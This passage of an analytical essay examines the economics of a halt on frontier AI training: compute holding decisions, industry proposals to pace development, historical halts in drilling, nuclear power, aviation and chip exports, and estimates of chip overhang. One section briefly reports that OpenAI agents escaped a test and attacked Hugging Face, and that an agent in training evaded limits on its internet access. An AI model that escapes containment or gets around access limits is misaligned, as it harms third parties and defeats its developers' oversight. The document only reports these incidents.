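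MacCarthy and Klaus doubt that a technical lead is worth much commercially. They think a permanent advantage is probably out of reach and that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They point out that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. This is weak evidence, because customers may want the extra capability but find it too expensive.

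We think a laboratory that held its capacity could plausibly lead one that sold by several months. The evidence gives little support for a permanent lead.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories argue that no single company or country can slow down alone.

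Anthropic had argued similarly in June that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). In its view, a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

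Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks for legislation but still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Under the proposed law, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power.

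None of these proposals would require a laboratory to sell its chips, but they would change the payoffs from holding them for training. Evaluators would help most when laboratories hold only out of distrust, because each laboratory could see what its rival was doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, seeing the rival sell would make holding more attractive, so an agreement would need a penalty of more than 11.5 for holding alone, or a rule that reduced the leader's prize.

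The waiting period would somewhat reduce the reward for getting ahead, because rivals would have two or three months to catch up before the leader could use its new model to build a better one. The leader could still sell the new model during that time.

Verification may also be harder than the proposals suggest. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories are giving evaluators less access than promised, to protect their intellectual property.

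A coordinated slowdown could also save the laboratories money. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, says it could offer "financial breathing room" to companies that must pay for successive research cycles while building capacity for customers. Hsiao adds that public evidence does not establish that costs motivated the calls for a slowdown.

In Grenadier's model, if two firms agreed to build as if they were one, the gain on each new plant would rise from 33 to 100, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. Competition authorities therefore have a reason to be suspicious of such agreements. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

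Another problem is that the proposal comes from Anthropic, which is currently winning the race it wants to slow, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* An agreement that kept every laboratory at its present pace would preserve Anthropic's lead, so a laboratory further back might want something in return for signing. Even so, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay, according to Alberto. President Trump and the Chinese government rejected it.

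### A halt in one country

If the United States alone halted training, its laboratories could hold all their capacity and still lose the lead to a foreign developer. Based on Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, Chinese developers that kept up their pace would match the halted American models in roughly that time and then pass them. They might be slower, because some of their progress probably comes from studying American models, and Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei implies and that Washington has other ways to restrain China.

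Foreign progress would lower R every month the halt lasted. If competition from abroad cut R by an extra 20% a year, the owner in the worked case who expects a one-year halt would sell after about ten months instead of 3.5 years. The two American laboratories would also have less reason to hold capacity to compete with each other, because neither could count on being first.

During the halt, American customers might switch to newer foreign models, unless the law barred those too. A laboratory that served only its own models would then lose earnings. A neocloud might lose nothing, because it could rent its chips to companies running open-weight models from China.

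The same competition would put pressure on Congress to end the halt. If that pressure raised λ from 1 to 1.5, the owner whose R was falling faster would hold for about 18 months instead of ten.

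## What firms did in earlier halts of unknown length

No government has stopped frontier training, but governments have stopped oil drilling, nuclear power, an airliner and chip exports without giving owners a reliable restart date. The owners' decisions are only a rough test of the holding rule, because there are few such cases and the owners rarely published their reasoning.

| Halt | How long it lasted | What the authority said about the end | What owners did |
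|---|---|---|---|
| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | 4.5 months, and 9 until the first new permit | Six months, later changed to 30 November at the latest | Most rigs waited, and about ten left within a year or so |
| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | Over 4 years until the first lasting restart | No date | By early 2026, 15 restarted, 18 idle, 21 retired |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | 20 months | No date | Boeing stored about 400 new aircraft, then stopped production for four months |
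| Nvidia's H20 and H200 exports to China, from 2025 | Unresolved in December 2026 | "Indefinitely" for the H20 | Nvidia wrote off stock, moved factory capacity, restarted, then stopped shipping |

### The 2010 drilling moratorium

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. A federal judge blocked the order in June. In July the department issued a new suspension that would run until 30 November unless the Secretary of the Interior ended it sooner, and he lifted it on 12 October.

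Drilling didn't resume that day. Oil companies first had to show that they could contain a deepwater blowout, and the department didn't issue a permit for the kind of well it had banned until 28 February 2011. Nobody had announced when permits would resume. An owner who planned around 30 November would have expected to restart about three months too early.

The rigs belonged to contractors, who rented them to oil companies for hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. A floating rig can sail to another country and do the same work there, so its owner had a much better alternative to waiting than the owner of a training cluster would have. Even so, only two of the 33 rigs had left by late August, the New York Times reported. Industry groups counted about ten departures by the following summer, many to Africa and South America.

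The contracts help explain why so many stayed. Suppose a rig can earn $400,000 a day abroad, but moving it takes 40 days and costs $10 million. If the owner earns nothing while waiting, moving pays when the halt will last more than 65 days. If the customer pays $300,000 a day to keep the rig on standby, moving pays only when the halt will last more than 260 days.

Some customers agreed with rig owners on a reduced standby rate, while others claimed that the moratorium released them from their contracts. Devon Energy paid Diamond Offshore about $31 million to end the contract on a rig that then went to Egypt. Owners who moved rigs abroad signed contracts there, so they couldn't bring the rigs back on the day the Gulf reopened.

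A federal interagency report in September 2010 found that rig operators had also kept most of their skilled workers and used the time to service and upgrade equipment. The staffing calculation for AI laboratories would predict this, since a trained crew costs little compared with the income from a working rig.

Seahawk Drilling, which owned shallow-water rigs, did not have the money to wait. The moratorium didn't cover shallow water, but permits there slowed sharply. Seahawk filed for bankruptcy in February 2011 and sold its 20 rigs for about $105 million to Hercules Offshore, a competitor with the same kind of rigs and enough money to wait for permits. Low gas prices and trouble in Mexico had already weakened Seahawk, so the permit delays were only part of the cause of its bankruptcy.

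Oil companies also influenced when the halt ended. Four of the largest announced in July 2010 that they would spend $1 billion on a system for containing deepwater blowouts, and another group offered equipment that BP had used on the spill. The department approved the first permit once the applicant had access to such equipment. By building what the regulator wanted, the industry raised the ending rate, which the holding rule treats as outside the owner's control. AI laboratories could do something similar if a halt depended on a safety test they could help develop, but they couldn't do much about a condition such as broad scientific consensus.

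Waiting would be harder in a frontier AI halt for two reasons. Rigs work for decades, so nine idle months cost their owners income but took little from the rigs' value. At the 30% obsolescence rate in the worked case, chips would lose about a fifth of their value in the same time. Rig owners could move their equipment abroad, whereas S. 4214 would restrict exports of computing hardware.

### Japan's reactors since 2011

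Japan had 54 commercial reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident the authorities withheld approval to restart them. The last running reactor stopped in May 2012, though the government had never ordered all of them to close.

Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran from July 2012 to September 2013. A new regulator introduced stricter safety rules in July 2013, and Sendai 1 became the first reactor to restart under them in August 2015. The government set no date for the others. Each needed a safety review and expensive upgrades, and its owner sought the consent of local politicians. Courts could also close a reactor after it restarted, and in March 2016 one ordered Takahama 3 to shut down only weeks after its restart. It stayed shut for more than a year.

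By early 2026, utilities had restarted 15 reactors and retired 21, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants. The other 18 were still idle. From July 2013, an idle reactor outside Fukushima had about a 4% chance of restarting in any year, which is a rough estimate of the ending rate. In the worked case, holding the training cluster was justified only if the ending rate was at least 62% a year.

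Utilities could justify keeping idle reactors with a 4% chance of restart each year partly because dismantling a reactor costs money. Its resale value is therefore negative, and keeping it postpones the expense. Suppose a reactor would be worth 100 if it restarted, dismantling would cost 20, and the utility's discount rate is 5%. Holding it is then worthwhile as long as upkeep is below about 6 a year. Retiring a reactor also means giving up a site that would be very hard to replace.

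The restart rate varied a lot by reactor type. The first ten reactors to restart under the new rules were all pressurised-water reactors. No boiling-water reactor, the type at Fukushima, restarted until Onagawa 2 in late 2024. In 2013, an owner of a boiling-water reactor who relied on the fleet average would have been far too optimistic. In an AI halt, a regulator might likewise approve some kinds of training years before others, and a cluster suited only to the largest runs would probably be among the last to restart.

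Utilities mainly scrapped small, old reactors. Nine of the 11 they retired outside Fukushima had an output below 600 megawatts. Safety upgrades can cost almost as much for a small reactor as for a large one. Over 20 years of running at 80% of capacity, upgrades costing ¥150 billion would add about ¥1.9 per kilowatt-hour for a 560-megawatt reactor and about ¥0.9 for a 1,180-megawatt one. The theory predicts this choice, because the cost of restarting lowers the resumption value and the small reactors were worth less to begin with.

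The timing of the retirements had more to do with accounting. Until 2015, a utility that retired a reactor early faced a large immediate loss. In March 2015 the industry ministry let utilities spread that loss over ten years and recover it from customers. Within a week, utilities announced the retirement of five reactors. The reactors themselves had not changed, and the old rules had apparently led utilities to keep them in reserve when the economic case for them was already weak. Technology firms that depreciate chips over six years could likewise delay selling them to avoid an immediate loss.

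Customers paid much of the cost of waiting. Japan Atomic Power has generated no electricity since 2011, but it kept receiving around ¥100 billion a year in fixed fees from the larger utilities that would buy its power. A neocloud would have similar support only if its customers were obliged to pay for chips they couldn't use.

The long wait also eroded skills. Tokyo Electric Power restarted its first reactor since the accident, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, in January 2026, nearly 14 years after it shut. By then many of the plant's operators had never run a reactor. The company could train them on simulators and send them to working plants, but AI firms could not give their engineers similar practice on large training runs if the law banned those runs everywhere.

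Age matters much less for a reactor than for a chip, partly because Japan changed how it measures a reactor's age. A 2012 law limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible extension of 20. A 2023 law lets operators exclude some of the time a reactor was shut for safety reviews or court orders, so a long halt uses up less of its permitted life. No law can preserve the value of idle chips in this way. A cluster losing value at a continuous rate of 30% a year would have kept about 28% of its value over the four years and three months that Sendai 1 was idle, and less than 2% over Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6's longer halt.

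Reactors also have no other use, so an idle one earns nothing, while an owner of AI chips could still serve customers in a halt that covered only training. Japan's utilities therefore held their reactors for longer than AI firms probably would hold their chips, and lost more money in the meantime.

### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The order had no end date, and Boeing's factory was still making planes that airlines could not fly. The FAA lifted the order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

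In April 2019 Boeing cut 737 production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 and parked the new MAX jets. It had about 400 in storage by December, when it announced that it would stop MAX production in January. It restarted production in late May 2020, almost six months before the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again.

Boeing's published expectations changed as the halt went on.

| When Boeing gave the estimate | Expected return or approval | Expected wait | Actual wait |
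|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Early in the fourth quarter of 2019 | About 3 months | 16 months |
| November 2019 | Mid-December 2019 | About 1 month | 12 months |
| January 2020 | Mid-2020 | About 5 months | 10 months |

*The actual wait runs from Boeing's estimate to the FAA's approval.*

All three estimates were far too short. Boeing had more information about the aircraft than anyone else, but the FAA decided what would count as fixed, and further problems emerged during the review. An owner who learns from a halt's length should become more pessimistic as it continues, but Boeing had become more optimistic by November, after eight months. In December the head of the FAA told the company that its schedule was unrealistic, and within days Boeing decided to stop production.

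The decision to keep building was easier to defend. Aircraft age slowly, and airlines had already ordered thousands. If each MAX cost $50 million to build, a month's output of 42 would tie up $2.1 billion, and holding it for a year would cost about $250 million in interest at 12%. In January 2020 Boeing expected the shutdown and slow restart to cause $4 billion of abnormal production costs. Four more months at 42 a month would have added 168 aircraft, and holding those for a year would have cost only about $1 billion in interest.

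On that rough calculation, Boeing should have kept building. We think cash better explains its decision to stop. Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so 400 stored aircraft would have tied up about $20 billion, less whatever customers had paid in advance. Boeing arranged a loan of nearly $14 billion in February 2020. It also said it wanted to deliver the stored aircraft first, which would be slow because each needed work before an airline could fly it. The stop happened to come just before the pandemic cut demand for new aircraft.

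Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, including the $4 billion. Of the rest, $8.3 billion was compensation for customers and $6.3 billion was higher production costs, and storage was a small part of the total.

Suppliers had less freedom to wait. Spirit AeroSystems, which makes most of the MAX fuselage, kept building 52 a month for a time while Boeing built 42, because both firms wanted to protect the supply chain. After Boeing stopped production, Spirit announced 2,800 layoffs. A long halt on AI construction could cause similar layoffs at firms that make cooling systems or electrical equipment, even if the AI laboratories kept their own staff.

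The delay also let many airlines cancel orders, because their contracts allowed it once an aircraft was more than a year late. Airlines cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, in large part because of the pandemic, but without the grounding many of them would have had to take their aircraft or pay to cancel. Some data-centre contracts contain similar clauses.

The FAA's approval did not reopen every market. Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, and Boeing's deliveries to China resumed only a year after that. About 250 aircraft were still in storage at the end of 2022.

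Chips would be much worse to store than aircraft. A MAX that waited 20 months was still nearly new. Over the same period, at a 30% obsolescence rate, chips would have lost about 39% of their value, and buyers could have chosen a newer generation. That is why the earlier limit for ordering chips with no permitted use was only about two months.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The halt most similar to the AI industry's situation was a halt on sales. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence. On 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

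Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the rule arrived. It expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments to suppliers, but was able to reuse some materials, and in May Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the stock as inventory "that cannot be sold or repurposed", but Nvidia did sell some H20s outside China in the following quarter. Fortune (2025) put the benefit at $180 million, or 4% of the charge.

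The loss was by then a sunk cost. Since the chips had almost no resale value and cost little to store, the holding rule favours keeping them in case the licences are granted.

The H20 licences came in August 2025, with little effect. The Trump administration planned to take 15% of the proceeds but had not published a regulation requiring this by the end of the month. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if the geopolitical problems went away. But in its accounts for the year to January 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported about $60 million of sales under those licences. An owner who treated the August announcement as the end of the halt would have overestimated the resumption value many times over.

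Washington also reversed its position on the H200, a stronger chip from the Hopper generation. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the January rule that followed. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers for domestic use, and exports could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which meant importing them and paying a 25% tariff. Nvidia later said it had not been able to pass any of that tariff on to customers, so the tariff lowered the value of reopening to the company.

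Washington granted the first licences to sell H200 chips to China in February 2026, but none were shipped. Nvidia had to decide whether to keep making the chips for China when Beijing might not allow the sales. On 5 March the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped H200 production for China and moved the capacity at TSMC, its main manufacturer, to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. Reuters repeated the report in *Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production After H200 Sales Blocked* (2026) but could not verify it. Twelve days later Huang said that Chinese customers had placed orders and that H200 production was restarting, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026).

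Reallocating the capacity made sense under the theory because the factory time had an excellent alternative use. Vera Rubin generated nearly $20 billion in revenue in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Holding factory time for the H200 would have meant giving up some of that revenue. The reported stop and restart also came much closer together than a copper mine's owner would choose, which suggests that switching costs were low or that Nvidia trusted the new orders.

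The orders turned out to be weak evidence. In its accounts for the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia (2026) still reported no H200 revenue from the licences and did not know whether China would allow any imports. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers and that none had shipped. Beijing was limiting imports because it wanted Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. In the next quarter's accounts, Nvidia (2026) reported a half-year charge of $0.4 billion for excess H200 stock and supplier commitments. By then it had shipped only a fraction of what Washington allowed, and those shipments were worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

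Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, though it didn't say how much of that came from the H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" those products and had left them out of its forecast. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she didn't explain why or say whether the stop was permanent. The day before her statement, the US government had tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

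CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who put the number of H200s held there at about 600,000. It is unclear who owned them. Nvidia's recorded Hopper sales to China under the licences came to at most about $3.3 billion by late October, or $5,500 for each chip in Hong Kong. An H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of the stock as sold. If the chips were worth $25,000 each and lost value at a continuously compounded rate of 30% a year, a year in storage would cost the owner almost $4 billion.

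In mainland China, though, prices rose because the ban had made the chips scarce. CNA reports that by the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for an eight-chip H200 server, roughly three times the price a year earlier. An owner in Hong Kong couldn't count on that price after the halt, because 600,000 chips arriving together would push it down. Today's high chip rents likewise don't reliably show what capacity will be worth on the day training resumes.

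Chinese customers also found substitutes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful but comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Nvidia stood to earn far more from a product designed to fit the law than from waiting for permission to sell a better one. AI laboratories could try the same thing by training models just below a legal threshold. The risk is that the government changes the rule, as it did after Nvidia designed the H20 to comply.

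In December 2026 the outcome was still open, but a permanent ban had become more likely. A scandal over Jensen Huang's personal relationships, during which he resigned and returned within two weeks, drew attention to Nvidia's sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The higher chance of a permanent halt, μ in the holding rule, gave anyone holding chips for China a stronger reason to sell them elsewhere.

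Nvidia could withstand this uncertainty because it could sell to the rest of the world. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, more than double the year before, and licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2% of that. A laboratory under a national halt could not train in another country, and its inference business would have to cover the whole cost of waiting. Nvidia's chips still aged as a laboratory's would, and the H200 was two generations behind Rubin by the time Nvidia had sold it to China in any quantity.

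### Pauses that the laboratories chose

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by earning rewards) for two weeks. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the pause covered the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

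A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models used tools. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The halt was therefore open-ended, although OpenAI itself would decide when the condition was met.

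Anthropic's pause was narrower. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

We found no public evidence of what either company did with the computing power these pauses freed. The theory predicts they would have moved it to customers or to other research. Anthropic spent nearly $1 billion a month on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a pause had idled a tenth of that computing for three weeks, the company would have paid about $70 million for capacity it didn't use.

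Neither pause tested the decision to hold or sell capacity. Chips that lose 30% of their value a year lose about 1% in two weeks, too little for any laboratory to give up capacity. Both companies could also end their pauses whenever they judged it safe, and they had reason to hurry because their rivals were still training. OpenAI's larger cost may have been a delayed product. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, so the computing already used on that model would earn nothing until its release.

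## How much computing power would remain when the halt ends

Opponents of a halt worry that a compute overhang, or unused computing power, would make AI progress jump when training resumed. Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, written for the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities that the government then lifts completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so laboratories can immediately train with far more computing power than before. Capabilities grow extremely fast until they return to their old trend, leaving safety researchers less time to study the newest models and society less time to adjust to them.

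The computing power available for training soon after a halt ends depends on whether chip makers keep producing better chips during the halt, whether owners keep their chips working, and how quickly laboratories can turn those chips to training. We think owners would keep most chips working in almost any halt. The number of new chips and the speed at which laboratories could use them would depend much more on the terms of the halt.

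### Selling moves chips, scrapping removes them

When a laboratory sells a training cluster, the total number of chips in the world stays the same. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that an Nvidia spokesperson, asked how long AI chips last, pointed to the second-hand market, where buyers use older chips for inference and other computing. The holding rule therefore helps predict who will own the chips when training resumes, but not how many there will be.

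Selling can still affect an overhang indirectly. Laboratories that had sold their chips might start training later after the halt, and heavy selling would reduce chip makers' orders because used chips compete with new ones.

Total computing power falls only if chips break or are scrapped faster than new ones are made. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 costs about $4,000 a year to keep, or 61 cents per rented hour. At an obsolescence rate of 30%, October's rent of $2.74 would fall to that level in about five years, and the owner would then scrap the chip. If half of all AI chips moved to inference and pushed rents down by 29%, owners would scrap their H100s a little over a year sooner.

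Resale prices are a poor guide to how much computing power is left. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson, quoted in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*, thinks chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. But a chip that has lost 90% of its value still performs as many operations per second as it did when new, so obsolescence has no direct effect on the size of an overhang.

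The evidence on how long chips physically last is mixed. Gulf News reports a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%, but the blogger Sean Goedecke collects evidence that chips last for many years. The head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020, and Google says some of its own chips are still in full use after eight years. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting Nvidia's chips puts the typical lifespan at three to six years.

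### The stock of chips in three kinds of halt

The stock of AI chips changes from year to year according to

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + new production.

Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which compare the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second with that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The stock had tripled that year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, chip makers would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the stock to about 53 million by the end of the year.

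The table assumes that a worldwide halt on training starts at that point and that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, Epoch AI's estimate of the historical rate. It also assumes that production would double every year without a halt. That is slower than the recent pace, because AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing as it has.

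| Case | Spending on new chips | Retired each year | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Up 54% a year | 10% | 114 | 234 | 475 |
| One-year halt with a stated end date | A tenth below the no-halt level | 10% | 107 | – | – |
| Open-ended halt | Flat | 10% | 91 | 137 | 196 |
| Halt that everyone believes is permanent | Halves every year | 25% | 61 | 60 | 54 |

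*Millions of H100-equivalents, starting from 53 million. Illustrative calculation.*

A one-year halt with a stated end date barely changes the stock of AI chips, because customers have already ordered most of the chips that would arrive and know when they can train with them. In the open-ended case, spending stays flat. Training uses at most about a third of all AI chips, and a budget that would have grown by 54% but then lost a third would end up about where it started.

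Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would almost quadruple over three years of an open-ended halt. This overhang is smaller than the argument usually implies. The stock tripled in 2025 alone, so a three-year halt would release little more than one recent year's growth. Laboratories would also have far less than the 475 million they would have had after three more years of normal growth.

In the permanent case, orders collapse and scrapping is heavy, so after three years the stock is about where it began. We think this case is too pessimistic for a ban on training alone, because customers would still want inference. If that demand held up, a permanent ban would look much like the open-ended case. The assumptions fit a ban that also covered most commercial uses. The smallest overhang would come if Congress unexpectedly repealed such a ban.

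The size of the remaining chip stock depends more on production than on retirement. In the open-ended case, raising the retirement rate from 10% to 25% lowers the stock after three years from 196 million to 161 million, while halving production lowers it to 117 million. With 10% of chips retiring, production would have to fall about 84% below its 2026 level for the stock to shrink in the first year.

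The starting figures could be well off, since most of the 90% confidence intervals on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page span a factor of about two. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, which it considers few because the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock. For the same reason, owners would have few worn-out chips to scrap early in a halt.

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. If a US construction ban prevented anyone from installing new chips in American data centres, the 38 million or so H100-equivalents already there would shrink to about 28 million after three years, assuming 10% were retired each year. Chips delivered during the ban would be stored or go to countries that allowed construction, and American owners would need new buildings before they could use the stored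 ones.

### Would chip makers cut back?

The 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything AI progress needs, including chips, research, supporting tools and people. Chip makers would invest less in new designs and factories. Laboratories would not quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause, because a shortage of any one of these inputs can hold up progress and some steps cannot start until others finish.

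One reader replied that a three-year pause would give Nvidia time to release three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64 and larger budgets a factor of eight, for a combined factor of about 32,000.

At Epoch AI's historical rate of 30% a year, the same money would buy only about 2.2 times as much computing after three years. The reply assumed a new generation every year, but its example, Nvidia's gaming cards, had been getting one about every two years. The factor for algorithmic progress is a guess, and much of that progress would depend on experiments that the halt might restrict.

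Other replies are stronger. Nvidia also sells chips for games, and demand for inference would keep growing while training was illegal. One reader expected existing commitments to delay any cut in chip research for a few years. The essay's author answered that chip makers had caused a shortage by being cautious during a boom, and would probably be even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly wanted less. The author also asked whether laboratories would really keep increasing their budgets through a ten-year pause.

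We think the replies are right about a halt that lasts a year or two and covers only training, because most AI chips do other work. Suppliers were also increasing shipments quickly in 2026. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. The essay's case is stronger for a halt that lasts a decade or also stops most inference.

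One participant in the debate would rather delay chip factories than training runs, because a factory that opens five years late can't make up the lost time the way software can. The stock calculation supports this preference for anyone mainly worried about an overhang, since only lower chip production would change the total stock much. Halting factories would also make every other use of AI chips more expensive.

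### How quickly chips could return to training

A laboratory that wanted inference chips back for training would have to outbid the customers using them. Suppose training took back a third of all chips on the day the halt ended. The rental price of the remaining chips would rise by about 22% if a 1% fall in price raises demand by 2%, or by half if it raises demand by only 1%. A laboratory with billions in revenue could afford either increase, so price alone would not keep chips in inference for long.

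Chips that firms installed during the halt might lack the fast links that a very large training run requires, though recent chips suggest that the difference between inference and training hardware is shrinking. An Epoch AI index that counts memory and communication between chips, as well as raw speed, shows capacity for inference by AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Better memory and faster links would also make chips better for training. But a frontier run also needs links between racks, a separate purchase that an inference provider might skip.

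Getting staff and permission could take longer than getting hardware. If Congress replaced the halt with licensing, laboratories might wait months for approval, as the deepwater drillers did.

How fast laboratories use up the overhang matters for safety as well as for owners. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people who fear an overhang usually think safety researchers will learn most from the last and most powerful models. Those researchers would lose time only if laboratories used up the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause, for example by doing a couple of years' work in months. The essay calls this unlikely, and a three- or fourfold increase in chips gives little reason to expect it. A large improvement in algorithms during the halt would be more worrying, because laboratories could copy new methods much faster than they could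 wire up new clusters.

### Pauses in other technologies

Heninger looked for technologies that had paused for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then caught up quickly because their inputs had improved in the meantime. He found no good example in 21 case studies and a database of 135 cost and production histories, several hundred graphs in all.

The closest case was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work, and made no significant progress until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record, the record rose very fast for two years, but it stalled again just short of its old trend. The most expensive of these cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, so a field with more money might have tried a jet engine much sooner.

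Some apparent overhangs had causes within the technology itself. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up because one generation needed three technical changes at once. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is a better test because the government lifted the ban on alcohol completely. Heninger found no good cost data, but Americans drank less after prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

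A reader of the post proposed the US Navy as a counter-example. The Washington Naval Treaty virtually stopped the building of new battleship fleets until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The reader calculated that American carrier strength rose from the equivalent of about 7 full-sized carriers to 61 during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. Heninger then looked at fleet tonnage and found a similar pattern for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history persuaded him that the data were unreliable and in places wrong by a factor of ten. The specialist also thought that any war with Japan would have produced many carriers, with or without a treaty.

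The naval case seems to us more useful as a warning about how a halt might end than as evidence of an overhang. Spending on ships rose sharply because the country was at war. If a government lifted an AI halt because it feared that a rival was breaking it, laboratories might get emergency budgets as well as stored chips, and the stock calculation would then understate the jump.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent, and when they do end, stricter rules often replace them. The US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the guidelines issued a year later were stricter than anything before the halt. A ban also ends the hype, so investors leave. Talented people leave more slowly than investors but take longer to return. A paused technology may also be an important source of demand for its own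 inputs, so pausing it reduces that demand. Record-breaking cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, whereas AI is one of the main markets for Nvidia's chips and the only market for Google's.

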